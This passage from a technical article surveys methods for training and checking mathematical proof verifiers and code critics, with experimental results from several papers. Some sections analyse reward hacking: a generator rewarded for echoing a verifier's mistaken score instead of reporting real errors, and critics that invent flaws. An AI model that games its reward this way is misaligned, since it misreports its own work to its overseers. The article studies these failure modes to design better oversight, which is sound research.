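The warning is overstated, because the generator's reward depends on what the verifier detects. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a score of 1. A generator that also misses the error and gives itself 1 earns the full reward of 1.00. A generator that reports the error and gives itself 0 earns only 0.76, because its score differs from the verifier's by 1 and the reward for its critique is multiplied by 0. In this case, training discourages accurate self-critique, because it rewards the generator for predicting the verifier's judgement even when that judgement is wrong.

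The evidence for the generator's self-assessment has the same limitation. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Shao and colleagues had the generator make 32 separate attempts at each problem and revise each one up to seven times. The final verifier rated the proofs that the generator scored highest much better than average. This shows that the generator and verifier agree about which proofs are better, but it doesn't test either against an expert.

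Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, adapted the method to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra but left out the reward for self-critique, setting the proof's weight to 1. Their generator's scores on 133 proof problems, graded by GPT-5.5, still rose greatly during training. They had less need for a signal from failed proofs, because they chose problems that the starting model solved in one to three of four attempts, and their training method kept groups with no signal from shrinking the batches. They didn't compare training with and without the self-critique reward, so its value remains unclear.

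### Labelling new proofs automatically

As a generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and the verifier needs harder examples. Labelling them takes experts longer. To speed up the work, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier several times on each proof and gave the experts its findings to review. Reviewing those findings was the task they had already trained a model to do, and they considered it easier than finding errors from scratch, so they automated it:

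1. The verifier writes $n$ separate critiques of a proof.
2. If a critique reports a defect and scores the proof 0 or 0.5, the model grades that critique $m$ times. The critique is valid if a majority of these meta-checks confirm its findings.
3. The program looks at the critiques with the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no critique reports a defect that survives the meta-checks, the label is 1. Any remaining proof goes to an expert or is dropped.

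Shao and colleagues don't give the values of $n$, $m$ and $k$. The following made-up results use eight critiques per proof, five meta-checks per critique that reports a defect, and a threshold of two valid critiques.

| Scores from the eight critiques | Which critiques survive the meta-checks | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Three give 0, five give 1 | Two of those giving 0 | 0 |
| One gives 0, seven give 1 | None | 1 |
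| One gives 0, seven give 1 | The one giving 0 | None: too few valid critiques |
| One gives 0, four give 0.5, three give 1 | All four giving 0.5, but not the one giving 0 | None: no valid critique has the lowest score |

In the first row, the label is 0 even though most critiques approve the proof, because one run may find an error that others miss. Read literally, the rule uses only the critiques with the lowest score, so in the last row a single invented fatal error prevents the program from using four sound critiques.

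#### Why the critiques need checking

Suppose one run has a 20% chance of catching the fatal flaw in a bad proof. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 catches it is

$$1-0.8^{16}\approx 0.97.$$

Running the verifier many times can therefore uncover flaws that it usually misses, but it also produces more false alarms. If each run has a 10% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

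$$1-0.9^{16}\approx 0.81.$$

A program that believed every reported flaw would mislabel about four in five sound proofs.

Now add five meta-checks for each critique, each with a 10% chance of wrongly confirming an invented flaw. The chance that at least three of the five confirm it is

$$\binom53 0.1^3\,0.9^2+\binom54 0.1^4\,0.9+0.1^5\approx 0.0086.$$

The chance that a given run reports a nonexistent flaw and the meta-checks confirm it is then 0.1 × 0.0086, or about 0.00086. If one valid critique is enough to set the label, the chance of mislabelling a sound proof after 16 runs falls from 81% to about 1.4%. The meta-checks rarely make the system miss a real flaw. If each confirms a real flaw 90% of the time, the system still catches 97% of the bad proofs.

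Raising the threshold to two valid critiques reduces false alarms further, to about one sound proof in 11,000. But only 86% of the bad proofs would then be labelled 0. Another 11% or 12% would have a single valid critique and get no label, and about 3% would still be labelled 1.

Missing even a small share of flaws can matter when most proofs are bad. If 200 of 1,000 attempts at hard problems were sound and 800 were fatally flawed, the system with a threshold of one would label about 197 sound proofs and 23 flawed ones as 1, so roughly one in ten of its top scores would be wrong.

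The subtlest flaws are also the most likely to be missed. If a single run catches a flaw 5% of the time, all 16 runs miss it 44% of the time, and it takes 64 runs to reduce that to about 4%. The verifier would learn the most from these flaws, so the number of runs has to increase as the generator's errors become harder to see.

### Whether repeated runs are independent

All of these figures assume that runs make mistakes independently of one another. That is a strong assumption when the same model reads the same proof each time and only the random sampling differs. An average detection rate of 20% could mean that the verifier has a 20% chance of catching each flaw in any run, or that it catches half the flaws 40% of the time and never catches the other half. In the second case, 16 runs would find only about 50% of the flaws, not 97%, and further runs would hardly help.

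The same applies to the meta-checks. Suppose one invented flaw in ten is so convincing that it misleads every meta-check, and the others mislead none. Each meta-check still wrongly confirms 10% of invented flaws on average, but a majority vote no longer helps. After 16 runs, the chance of mislabelling a sound proof would be about 15%, roughly eleven times the earlier figure.

Moshkov and colleagues audited their own verifiers, and the results give some idea of how repeated runs behave. They took 300 proofs from their system's development run and had two versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra each judge every proof eight times. A proof passed only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. They used a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to decide which proofs were correct.

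| Judgements that must give full marks | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The unanimous rule rejected 81.3% of the proofs that the jury considered correct, which is coincidentally close to the 81% in the made-up example. The sample overrepresented difficult proofs that had scored well, so the rates don't apply to proofs in general, and the jury could have missed flaws. Still, the rates suggest that false alarms can accumulate about as fast as the simple arithmetic predicts.

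Moshkov and colleagues could tolerate this because they used the rule to decide when to stop searching for a proof. Wrongly rejecting a good proof only prolongs the search, and the proof usually stays available for revision or submission. In a system that labels training data, the same mistake would train the verifier to grade a sound proof as bad.

Counting votes differently doesn't solve the problem. Allowing two dissenting judgements out of 16 meant that some previously rejected correct proofs were accepted, but so were about as many incorrect ones. A lone objection may be invented, or it may be the only one that identifies a real flaw, and the vote count doesn't distinguish the two. Meta-checks might, because they examine the objection itself. The audit gives a reason to use meta-checks, but it didn't test whether they work.

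The audit also found a mistake that meta-checks could not have corrected. Of the 25 proofs that passed unanimously, the jury gave 23 full marks, took one point off another, and gave the remaining one 0. That proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample disproved its conclusion. All 16 judgements had given it full marks, as had eight more from a third version of the model. Because no critique reported a defect, automatic labelling would have had nothing to meta-check and would have given the proof a label of 1.

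### The training cycle and its last two rounds

Shao and colleagues repeated this process over several rounds. In each round, they trained the verifier first, then used it as the starting point for the generator. The generator's new proofs supplied harder examples for the next verifier.

From the second round onwards, the researchers trained the verifier starting from a model that could both write and verify proofs. They built that model by rejection fine-tuning, which samples many outputs, keeps the ones that pass a quality check and trains the model to imitate them. The final generator could also verify proofs, and it did both jobs in the search for proofs of the hardest problems.

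When one model both writes and judges proofs, what it learns from one task can help with the other. The Nemotron audit provides weak evidence of this. When Moshkov and colleagues trained one version of the model only to write proofs, it also became a stricter verifier. When a proof needed eight favourable judgements out of eight to be accepted, this version accepted 12.4% of the incorrect proofs, compared with 31.6% for the original model. But it also rejected 64.2% of the correct ones, up from 22.8%, so it was not clearly a better verifier.

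DeepSeek later extended the idea beyond mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that grades its own responses against rubrics on tasks with no simple automatic check, and training improves its answers and its grading together. When one model is both generator and verifier, the two roles may have the same gaps in knowledge, so the verifier may miss errors that the generator didn't recognise while writing.

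In the last two rounds of training for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, automatic labels entirely replaced human annotation. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they don't give the number of proofs checked or the rate of agreement.

A wrong label can make the verifier worse at finding the same error in the next round. Suppose all the critiques miss a certain kind of fatal flaw, so the program labels the proof 1. If the verifier later catches the flaw and gives the proof 0, its score reward is 0, which makes its total reward 0 however accurate its critique is. If it misses the flaw again, it earns 1. Expert-labelled proofs from earlier rounds could counteract this if they include the same kind of flaw and remain in the training data.

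The quality checks could reveal such errors only if the experts read the proofs themselves. If they reviewed only the flaws the verifier had reported, as in the earlier, partly automated stage, they would be unlikely to notice an error that every critique had missed.

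## Experiments that reward a verifier for sound reasons

Shao and colleagues measured the effect of meta-verification with the same meta-verifier that had supplied the reward. In a cleaner comparison, Kong and colleagues trained one version of their verifier with a reward for correct verdicts and another with a reward that also depended on the reasons, then compared both versions' verdicts with experts' verdicts.

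### One verifier trained with two rewards

Both versions started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B and were trained with GRPO. The first received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the expert's and 0 otherwise. For the second, GPT-OSS-120B compared each critique with the expert's annotation and assigned a reward of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0, the scale used in VerifierBench. Unlike ProofVerifier's fluency judge, this grader assesses the mathematics.

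The second reward still gives 0.5 to a critique that rejects a bad proof because of an invented error, but under GRPO this is a weaker incentive than it might seem. In the earlier group of four critiques of a worthless proof, one names the real flaw, two invent errors and one accepts the proof. A verdict reward gives the first three critiques an advantage of +0.58 each. With rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training no longer reinforces the invented errors. If the fourth critique also rejects the proof for an invented error, the sound critique gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

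Kong and colleagues tested both versions on 94 proofs kept out of training, then added three other components to the second version, one after another.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for the reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| … with more annotated proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
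| … and repaired proofs as positive examples | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| … and eight passes that must all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

Rewarding the reasons raised the TNR by 4.8 points and the balanced F1 score by 2.6 compared with rewarding only the verdict. The TPR barely changed, so the verifier caught more bad proofs without rejecting many more good ones.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. If the procedure gave each proof one verdict, the rates in the last row fit only one split of the 94 proofs, 34 valid and 60 invalid. The gain in TNR is then about three more invalid proofs rejected out of 60. A TNR near 70% measured on 60 proofs has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The error in the difference is probably smaller because both versions judged the same proofs, but a second training run with the same reward might easily shift the result by a proof or two.

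The other additions had larger effects. The extra annotations covered difficult proofs, most of them flawed, and made the verifier so strict that it rejected over 40% of valid proofs. To correct this, Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and kept the repairs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 judged correct. This produced about 1,200 positive examples. Together, the extra annotations and repaired proofs raised balanced F1 by 10.1 points, almost four times as much as rewarding the reasons did. A developer with a limited budget would benefit from balancing the training data first.

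Pessimistic verification added only 3.0 points. A single pass of Kong and colleagues' verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs. If eight passes made independent mistakes, all eight would accept only about 19% of valid proofs. They accepted 79.4%, so the verifier must reject nearly the same valid proofs every time. By contrast, the Nemotron verifiers that Moshkov and colleagues audited raised more false alarms as the number of judgements grew. Repetition was safer for Kong and colleagues' verifier, but a verifier that repeats its verdicts also gains little from extra passes.

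The experiment provides limited evidence about DeepSeek's method for two reasons. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the grader had an expert's annotation. Also, the rise in TNR may be due as much to penalties for missing the fatal error as to penalties for false claims. The result therefore supports rewarding agreement with an expert's reasons, but it doesn't show whether a grader without the annotation would do as well.

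The table also gives scores only for verdicts, so it doesn't show how many of the second version's critiques were sound or whether that version reported fewer nonexistent errors than the first.

### Voting on steps or revising one verification

A second judgement can also improve a verifier's training data. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, set out to train PRMs without human labels or known answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged every step as correct or incorrect. The researchers tried several ways of getting better labels out of the same judge:

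- In **step voting**, the judge verifies a solution 16 times and the majority decides each step. The training example is one of the 16 verifications that matches the majority on every step.
- In **outcome voting**, the majority decides only whether the answer is correct, and the training example is any verification that agrees.
- In **critique**, the judge verifies the solution once, criticises its own verification, and merges the two into a revised one.
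- In **outcome voting plus critique**, the judge criticises and revises the verification that outcome voting selected.

Suppose the judge's first verification of the crates solution objects to step 3 but accepts the wrong addition in step 2. A critique could point out the missed error, and the revised verification would then mark both steps as wrong. Step voting would catch the error only if most of the 16 verifications had marked it wrong. A critique can also lead to the removal of a false objection, so it does more than DeepSeek's meta-verifier.

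Rahman and colleagues trained a separate PRM on each set of labels, with about 63,000 examples per set, and tested each PRM on ProcessBench. Some PRMs only judged the steps, while others wrote out their reasoning before each judgement. The comparison includes a judge that knew the final answer.

| Source of the labels | Model calls per solution | F1, judgements only | F1, with written reasoning |
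|---|---|---|---|
| One verification | 1 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Critique | 3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome voting | 16 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome voting plus critique | 18 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step voting | 16 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One verification with the known answer | 1 | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Step voting, which adds more first-level checks, scored highest in both columns, but it took 16 calls to the judge. Critique took three: the verification, the criticism and the merger. For PRMs that give only judgements, critique achieved just over half the improvement of step voting (1.9 points against 3.6) with two extra calls instead of 15. With written reasoning, it achieved less than half (2.3 points against 5.9). Calls are a crude measure of compute, because a critique has to read the verification as well as the solution, but the difference in calls is too large for that to matter much.

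The two rows for outcome voting make a tighter comparison, since one adds a critique to the other. The critique raised F1 by 0.3 points in one column and lowered it by 1.3 in the other. Each figure comes from one trained model, and differences of this size could be chance. These results provide no evidence that a critique improves a verification that has already won a vote.

In the last row, a judge that knew the right answer produced worse labels than one that voted without it. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer anchors the judge, which then accepts flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and faults sound steps in those that don't. In the crates solution, a judge that knew 55 was right might accept the wrong addition. An answer key is therefore a poor substitute for the expert annotations that Kong and colleagues used, which concern the reasoning itself.

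#### Training a generator with the PRM

Rahman and colleagues then used PRMs trained on step-voting labels to reward a generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward was the PRM's final verdict on whether the answer was correct, provided the solution followed a fixed format. The generator's average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 34.5% before reinforcement learning to 47.4% with the PRM that wrote out its reasoning, and to 43.9% with ordinary answer matching.

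These figures rest on one attempt per problem, and on the two 30-problem AIME papers the PRM leads by a single problem. A second set of results, averaged over 16 attempts, is less noisy. The PRM still leads there, averaging 45.2% across the six scores against 41.4% for answer matching. This is striking for a reward that uses no answer key, although the PRM has twice as many parameters as the generator and has to be run on every solution.

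The experiment did not test critique, because no generator trained against a PRM that had learned from critique labels. But it casts doubt on using ProcessBench to predict which labels would work best. The PRM without written reasoning scored higher on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7), but the generator trained against it reached only 44.1% on the six tests, or 40.3% averaged over 16 attempts, which is below answer matching. A two-point difference between voting and critique on ProcessBench may therefore not carry over to training.

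### When the final judge has to trust every flag

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested a verifier that needs no training and includes a check on the errors it reports. A language model first rewrites a proof as a series of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. The model then checks each module separately, taking as given the results that the module relies on. Finally, a judge that the paper calls the calibrator reviews the flagged errors and decides which steps of the original proof are wrong.

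Checking modules separately keeps each task short, but it can also lead the checker to report errors that the original proof doesn't contain. Suppose the rewriter splits up the proof about odd numbers and omits that $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from the module that concludes that $2(a+b+1)$ is even. A checker that sees only this module would be right to object, but the rewriting introduced the gap. Each extra module also gives the checker another chance to raise a false alarm.

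The calibrator decides whether each flag is genuine or an artefact, regrades every step itself, and adds errors that the module checks missed. To test how much these tasks matter, Barkallah and colleagues compared it with a version told to treat every flag as true and only assign each one to a step of the original solution. They ran both versions on the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, eight times each, with GPT-5.4 mini in every role. Both versions received the same flags in all 1,600 runs, so only the calibrator's instructions differed.

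Barkallah and colleagues plot precision (the share of steps marked wrong that really are wrong) against recall (the share of wrong steps that the verifier marks). They compare their method with a plain judge, which reads the solution once and marks each step. The full method's curve lies above the plain judge's. When the calibrator had to accept the flags without reviewing them, the whole curve fell below the plain judge's, so rewriting the proof and checking its modules helped only when the results were then reviewed.

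This is the most direct evidence among these experiments that a list of reported errors needs checking. It doesn't isolate the effect of checking flags, because the restricted calibrator also couldn't grade the steps or find missed errors. Another version, which received the rewritten proof but no flags and had to find the errors in a single call, helps to separate the effects. It beat the plain judge but fell short of the full method. So a judge with the rewritten proof does reasonably well by itself, and flags improve its work if it is allowed to reject some of them but harm it otherwise.

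Splitting the work into many small checks doesn't explain the gain either. Barkallah and colleagues tried a version without rewriting, which made one call for each original step and showed the model the whole solution every time. It used 9.3 calls per solution, close to the 9.9 that the module checks needed, but marked few steps as wrong. It took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the recall that the plain judge reached with one call.

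Together, all eight runs of the full method flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof than the plain judge, while both found around 90% of the wrong steps. On whole proofs, the full method recognised more of the flawed ones, but its precision was not always better than the plain judge's.

Because Hard2Verify doesn't check the verifier's reasons, Barkallah and colleagues also built a small benchmark that does, using 16 research-level proofs and the 24 errors that expert referees had reported in them. GPT-5.5 acted as verifier and also decided whether a reported error matched one of the referees'. In a single run, the full method found 66% of the errors and the plain judge found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Their precision was nearly the same (77% and 76%). The comparison didn't include a version without the calibrator, so it doesn't show how much the final check contributed.

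### Pointing to the error in an image

A written critique is hard to grade automatically because the grader has to understand it. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using images. Its verifier takes an image and a text prompt and judges whether they match. If they don't, it must describe the error or draw a box around it.

The training data included the correct boxes because a program had planted most of the errors. In one method, GPT-5 described an image accurately, then altered the description, for example by changing a colour, and recorded which part of the image no longer matched. In the other, software erased an object from the image and kept the original description. This check is also reference-based, but it is cheap because the planted errors replaced expert annotations.

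#### Boxes or words

Scoring a box takes only arithmetic. The score is the area where the verifier's box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}.$$

The verifier earned the reward if this ratio reached 0.6. For two 10-by-10 boxes, a sideways shift of 2 passes, with a ratio of 80/120, or 0.67, but a shift of 3 fails, with 70/130, or 0.54. For written explanations, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, judged whether the verifier's text meant the same as the reference text.

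Zhang and colleagues trained two verifiers for 80 steps with each kind of reward. On ViVerBench, a test of verdicts on images, the results were almost identical:

| Checked part of the critique | OmniVerifier-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| Written explanation | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| Box around the error | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Point inside the error | 66.2% | 67.1% |

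Boxes and text tied on accuracy, despite the paper's claim that boxes "beat" text. Boxes were faster, though. Scoring one took 0.021 milliseconds, compared with 20.2 milliseconds for a written explanation, and each training step was about a fifth shorter.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a fixed rule prevents reward hacking. A verifier can't raise its score under a formula by being persuasive, but it can still earn the reward for the wrong reason. If the prompt asks for a red cup and the image shows a blue one, a box around the cup is correct even if the verifier believes the cup should have been a bowl.

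#### Multiplied or separate rewards

In the experiments with boxes and words, the verifier's reward on a bad image was the product of a reward for the verdict and a reward for the explanation, much as in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Zhang and colleagues then tried separating the two rewards, using the full set of images to reward verdicts alone and adding a second copy of the bad images to reward boxes alone. This let the verifier earn the box reward whatever its verdict on the image would have been.

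Their argument for separation is that a product throws away information. When the verifier wrongly accepts a bad image, the product is 0 and training learns nothing about where the error was. Write $p$ for the probability that the verifier rejects a bad image, and $S$ for the signal-to-noise ratio of the box gradient under separate rewards, meaning its squared average divided by its variance. Multiplying the gradient by a yes-or-no variable that is 1 with probability $p$ changes the ratio to

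$$S_{\text{joint}}=\frac{pS}{1+(1-p)S}.$$

With $p=0.65$ and $S=1$, the ratio falls to 0.48, a moderate loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the box signal could almost vanish early in training because $p$ may be close to zero. That seems unlikely for their models, which began with about 65% of verdicts right, unless they accepted nearly every bad image. The problem could matter for a very lenient verifier.

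The experiments support separation, but how much it helps depends greatly on the measure. The right-hand column below combines results from 200 synthetic and 200 real-world images that contained an error and were not used in training.

| Verifier and training | Right verdicts on ViVerBench | Errors located, of 400 images |
|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B, before | 65.0% | 27.8% |
| … multiplied rewards | 66.1% | 52.0% |
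| … separate rewards | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 65.4% | 35.0% |
| … multiplied rewards | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| … separate rewards | 68.0% | 75.3% |

The second copy of the bad images made the batches 50% larger, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal batch sizes. Separate rewards still produced verdict scores 0.6 to 0.9 points higher.

Both verifiers learned to find errors far better, but their verdicts improved by only two or three points, and unevenly. With separate rewards, OmniVerifier-7B rose from 52.7% to 71.0% on counting tasks, where locating objects helps, but fell from 72.8% to 58.9% on robotics tasks. Shao and colleagues similarly reported better critiques with no change in the accuracy of the scores. Testing only the verdicts could easily miss most of the effect of such training.

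Even the small gains in verdict scores may not come from checking the explanation, because no version was trained for the same 80 steps with a reward for verdicts alone. OmniVerifier-7B had already been trained with verdict rewards on the same data, so its starting score is a partial control, but more of that training might also have raised that score by a point. Qwen3-VL-8B has no such control.

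Multiplying the rewards may still be right for DeepSeek, despite the result in favour of separate rewards. Its meta-verifier gives full marks to a critique that reports no defects, so a verifier could earn a separate reward for its reasoning by reporting none. Zhang and colleagues didn't have this problem, because every image in the second copy contained an error and a missing box earned nothing. Separate rewards are safe when, as in their experiment, the grader knows what the verifier should have found.

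### The price of a second-level check

In the experiments by Kong, Rahman and Barkallah and their colleagues, systems that examined the reasons behind a judgement did better than comparable ones that didn't, except for the critique that Rahman and colleagues added after a vote. The results are mixed on whether this examination helps more than using the same computing power for further ordinary verifications. In *ScalePRM*, step voting beat critique but used five times as many calls. In the work by Barkallah and colleagues, however, extra ordinary checks achieved little. Flags from the module checks did harm without a review. On the research-level proofs, the plain judge found hardly any more errors with repeated runs, while the full method's recall rose from 66% to 71%.

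The two kinds of check can also require extra computation at different times. Kong and colleagues compared each critique the verifier wrote with expert reasons, but only during training. Once trained, the verifier took no more compute to run than one trained on verdicts. Pessimistic verification needs eight passes over every proof whenever the system is used. The two gains in balanced F1 were about equal (2.6 and 3.0 points), so rewarding the reasons would take less compute overall if the verifier judged enough proofs. This calculation leaves out the experts' time, which could easily cost more than the computing.

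An equal-compute version of the *ScalePRM* experiment would compare one critique with a vote among three verifications. Rahman and colleagues did not run it, but another of their measurements allows a rough guess at the result. They labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the judge's labels. A single verification agreed with the hand labels on 76% of the steps, and step voting agreed on 89%. If the judge made independent mistakes with a probability of 24%, a majority vote among 16 verifications would be right about 99% of the time. The lower figure of 89% suggests that the judge repeatedly gets some steps wrong.

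Suppose, as a simple model, that the judge is always wrong on 11% of the steps and right 85% of the time on the others. One verification then gets 76% of all steps right and 16 votes get 89%, as observed. Three votes would get

$$0.89\,\big(0.85^3+3\cdot0.85^2\cdot0.15\big)\approx 0.84,$$

or about 84%, which is already more than half of the improvement. Critique captured about half of the gain in F1 with the same three calls, so the two methods might come out roughly level. The model is crude, and better labels need not raise F1 in proportion.

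More votes can't correct the steps that the judge always gets wrong. A critique by the same judge can help with those steps only if the judge is better at checking an objection than at judging the solution directly.

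## Whether checking a critique is easier than writing one

Shao and colleagues claim that checking the errors a verifier reports is easier than finding errors from scratch, and that models need fewer examples to learn to do it. They based both claims on their experience of annotating proofs and didn't test either one separately. Their automatic labelling depends on the first claim, because a meta-verifier that is poor at checking will confirm invented errors. Other researchers have compared the difficulty of the two tasks, in people and in models, but not the number of examples a model needs to learn each.

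### What a checker has to establish

The idea is older than meta-verification. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, justify it by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Write $V(q,a,c)=1$ if a checker accepts $c$ as a valid critique of answer $a$ to question $q$. An answer is then acceptable if

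$$V(q,a,c)=0\quad\text{for every critique } c.$$

A powerful model does the harder task of searching through possible critiques, and the checker judges only the ones the model finds. This works if every real flaw has some critique that the checker would accept, and if the checker never accepts a false critique.

Saunders and colleagues gave their models puzzles that vary in how hard a critique is to check. In one of them, 3-SAT, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause lists three conditions and holds if at least one is met. A critique names a clause that fails. Finding that clause may mean going through all of them, but confirming that it fails only takes looking up three values.

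In the addition puzzle, a critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one. To confirm that the hundred-thousands digit of 505,579 + 900,050 is 4, we add 5 and 9 and see that nothing carries over from the column to the right. But in 999,999 + 1, the carry starts in the last column and runs through all the others, so checking the first digit means doing the whole sum.

Objections to proofs vary in the same way:

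| Objection | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The crates solution leaves out Thursday's sales | Reading step 1 | Reading step 1 |
| The circle proof never shows that a shortest curve exists | Reading the whole proof | Finding the passage that shows it |
| A step in the SOS game doesn't follow from the facts given | A counterexample | Proving the step |

The last row fits the premise least well. The step was true, but a meta-verifier could dismiss the objection only by proving the step, which is a generator's task.

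When a critique names an error, a reader has fewer steps to check. Suppose the reader judges each step correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of judging all ten steps of a sound proof correctly is $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$, while the chance of judging one disputed step correctly is 0.95. But this comparison overstates the advantage, because the disputed steps are the ones that already looked wrong to a verifier, and they may well look wrong to a similar model too.

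### Detecting a flaw without being able to name it

A checker can only judge the critiques it receives, and a model may recognise that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap in 2022, using models far weaker than today's. They trained each model to summarise what a passage says about a topic, predict whether a summary has a flaw, and write critiques. They trained other models on the puzzles.

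The test was to choose the better of two answers to the same question. One method picked the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the other, people judged whether each answer's critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the method picked the answer with the less serious critique. For the puzzles, a program replaced the human judges.

Choosing answers by the model's flaw predictions worked better than choosing them by its critiques for the summaries and for 3-SAT, but worse for addition and for a set of reading questions. The gap for summaries stayed roughly constant as model size increased. The 3-SAT result is striking because a failed clause is trivial to check, yet the model could recognise a bad assignment more reliably than it could point to a clause that failed.

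Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might judge a summary partly by its writing style, having learned that some writers make more mistakes. Such a verifier would often give the right score but have no true reason to offer for it. A meta-verifier could reject a made-up reason but couldn't supply the real one, even if the real one would be easy to check.

Models that write critiques can, though, catch bugs that a yes-or-no classifier misses. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. On the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, models that wrote critiques still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

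### People who check a model's critiques

Saunders and colleagues also compared people who had to find flaws in summaries themselves with people who could start from a model's list. For each summarization task, they assigned six labellers, one to each condition: three kinds of summary, each with and without help. Labellers with help saw eight critiques by the model, along with its estimate of how useful each was. In one kind of summary, the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was.

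Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, each with a standard error of 5 points. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the helped labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unhelped labellers' critiques. Help therefore led labellers to find more real flaws without making them noticeably more willing to accept false ones, as the premise predicts. However, the task was fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for harder material.

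Another of their measurements fits the premise less well. When two labellers compared critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, and two critiques may be closer in quality than two summaries. Even so, we would expect people to agree more about critiques if they were much easier to judge.

#### Bugs caught and bugs invented

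McAleese and colleagues studied the question in code, with stronger models. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, from the GPT-4 family of models, using contractors' ratings of critiques. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to write their own critique.

The critics that caught more bugs also invented more. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

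$$r+\lambda h,$$

where $r$ is a learned estimate of the critique's quality, $h$ is the number of passages it comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how much length is worth. A higher $\lambda$ gave longer critiques, which were more likely to include a given bug and also more likely to include a false or trivial complaint. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training. The answer depends on the premise: if someone can discard false complaints cheaply, it makes sense to collect a long list.

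In human-model teams, a contractor received CriticGPT's critique and edited it. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them but seldom added their own, so in practice the model found the errors and the person checked them. Contractors working alone missed many more problems than the teams did. The teams' critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented or trivial complaints. At the same level of completeness, the teams did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting of $\lambda$.

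This supports the premise, because people who overlooked bugs on their own could still weed out false reports, though not very well. The teams' critiques contained more invented and trivial complaints than those of people working alone, so the contractors let through objections they would probably not have raised themselves. The improvement also made little difference to overall ratings. On code with known errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unaided person's in 62.8% of comparisons, and preferred the team's to an unaided person's in 60.4%.

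#### When a critique changes someone's mind

It is hard to tell whether a critique has informed a reader or merely persuaded them. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly on subjects other than code, that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the critique and reconsidered the answer, lowering the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

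The difference could come from real errors that the first reviewer missed, from false critiques that convinced the second, or from both. The comparison is also uneven because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had singled out. The underlying difficulty, according to Saunders and colleagues, is that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one.

Experiments with a known right answer avoid this problem. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed a set of tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them.

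The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't find the bugs, since they had sampled many solutions per problem but only one critique per solution. If so, the experiment leaves open whether people could have checked a correct critique, but it shows that checking critiques helps little when none of them names the real error, which is more likely on hard problems.

#### With the answer in hand

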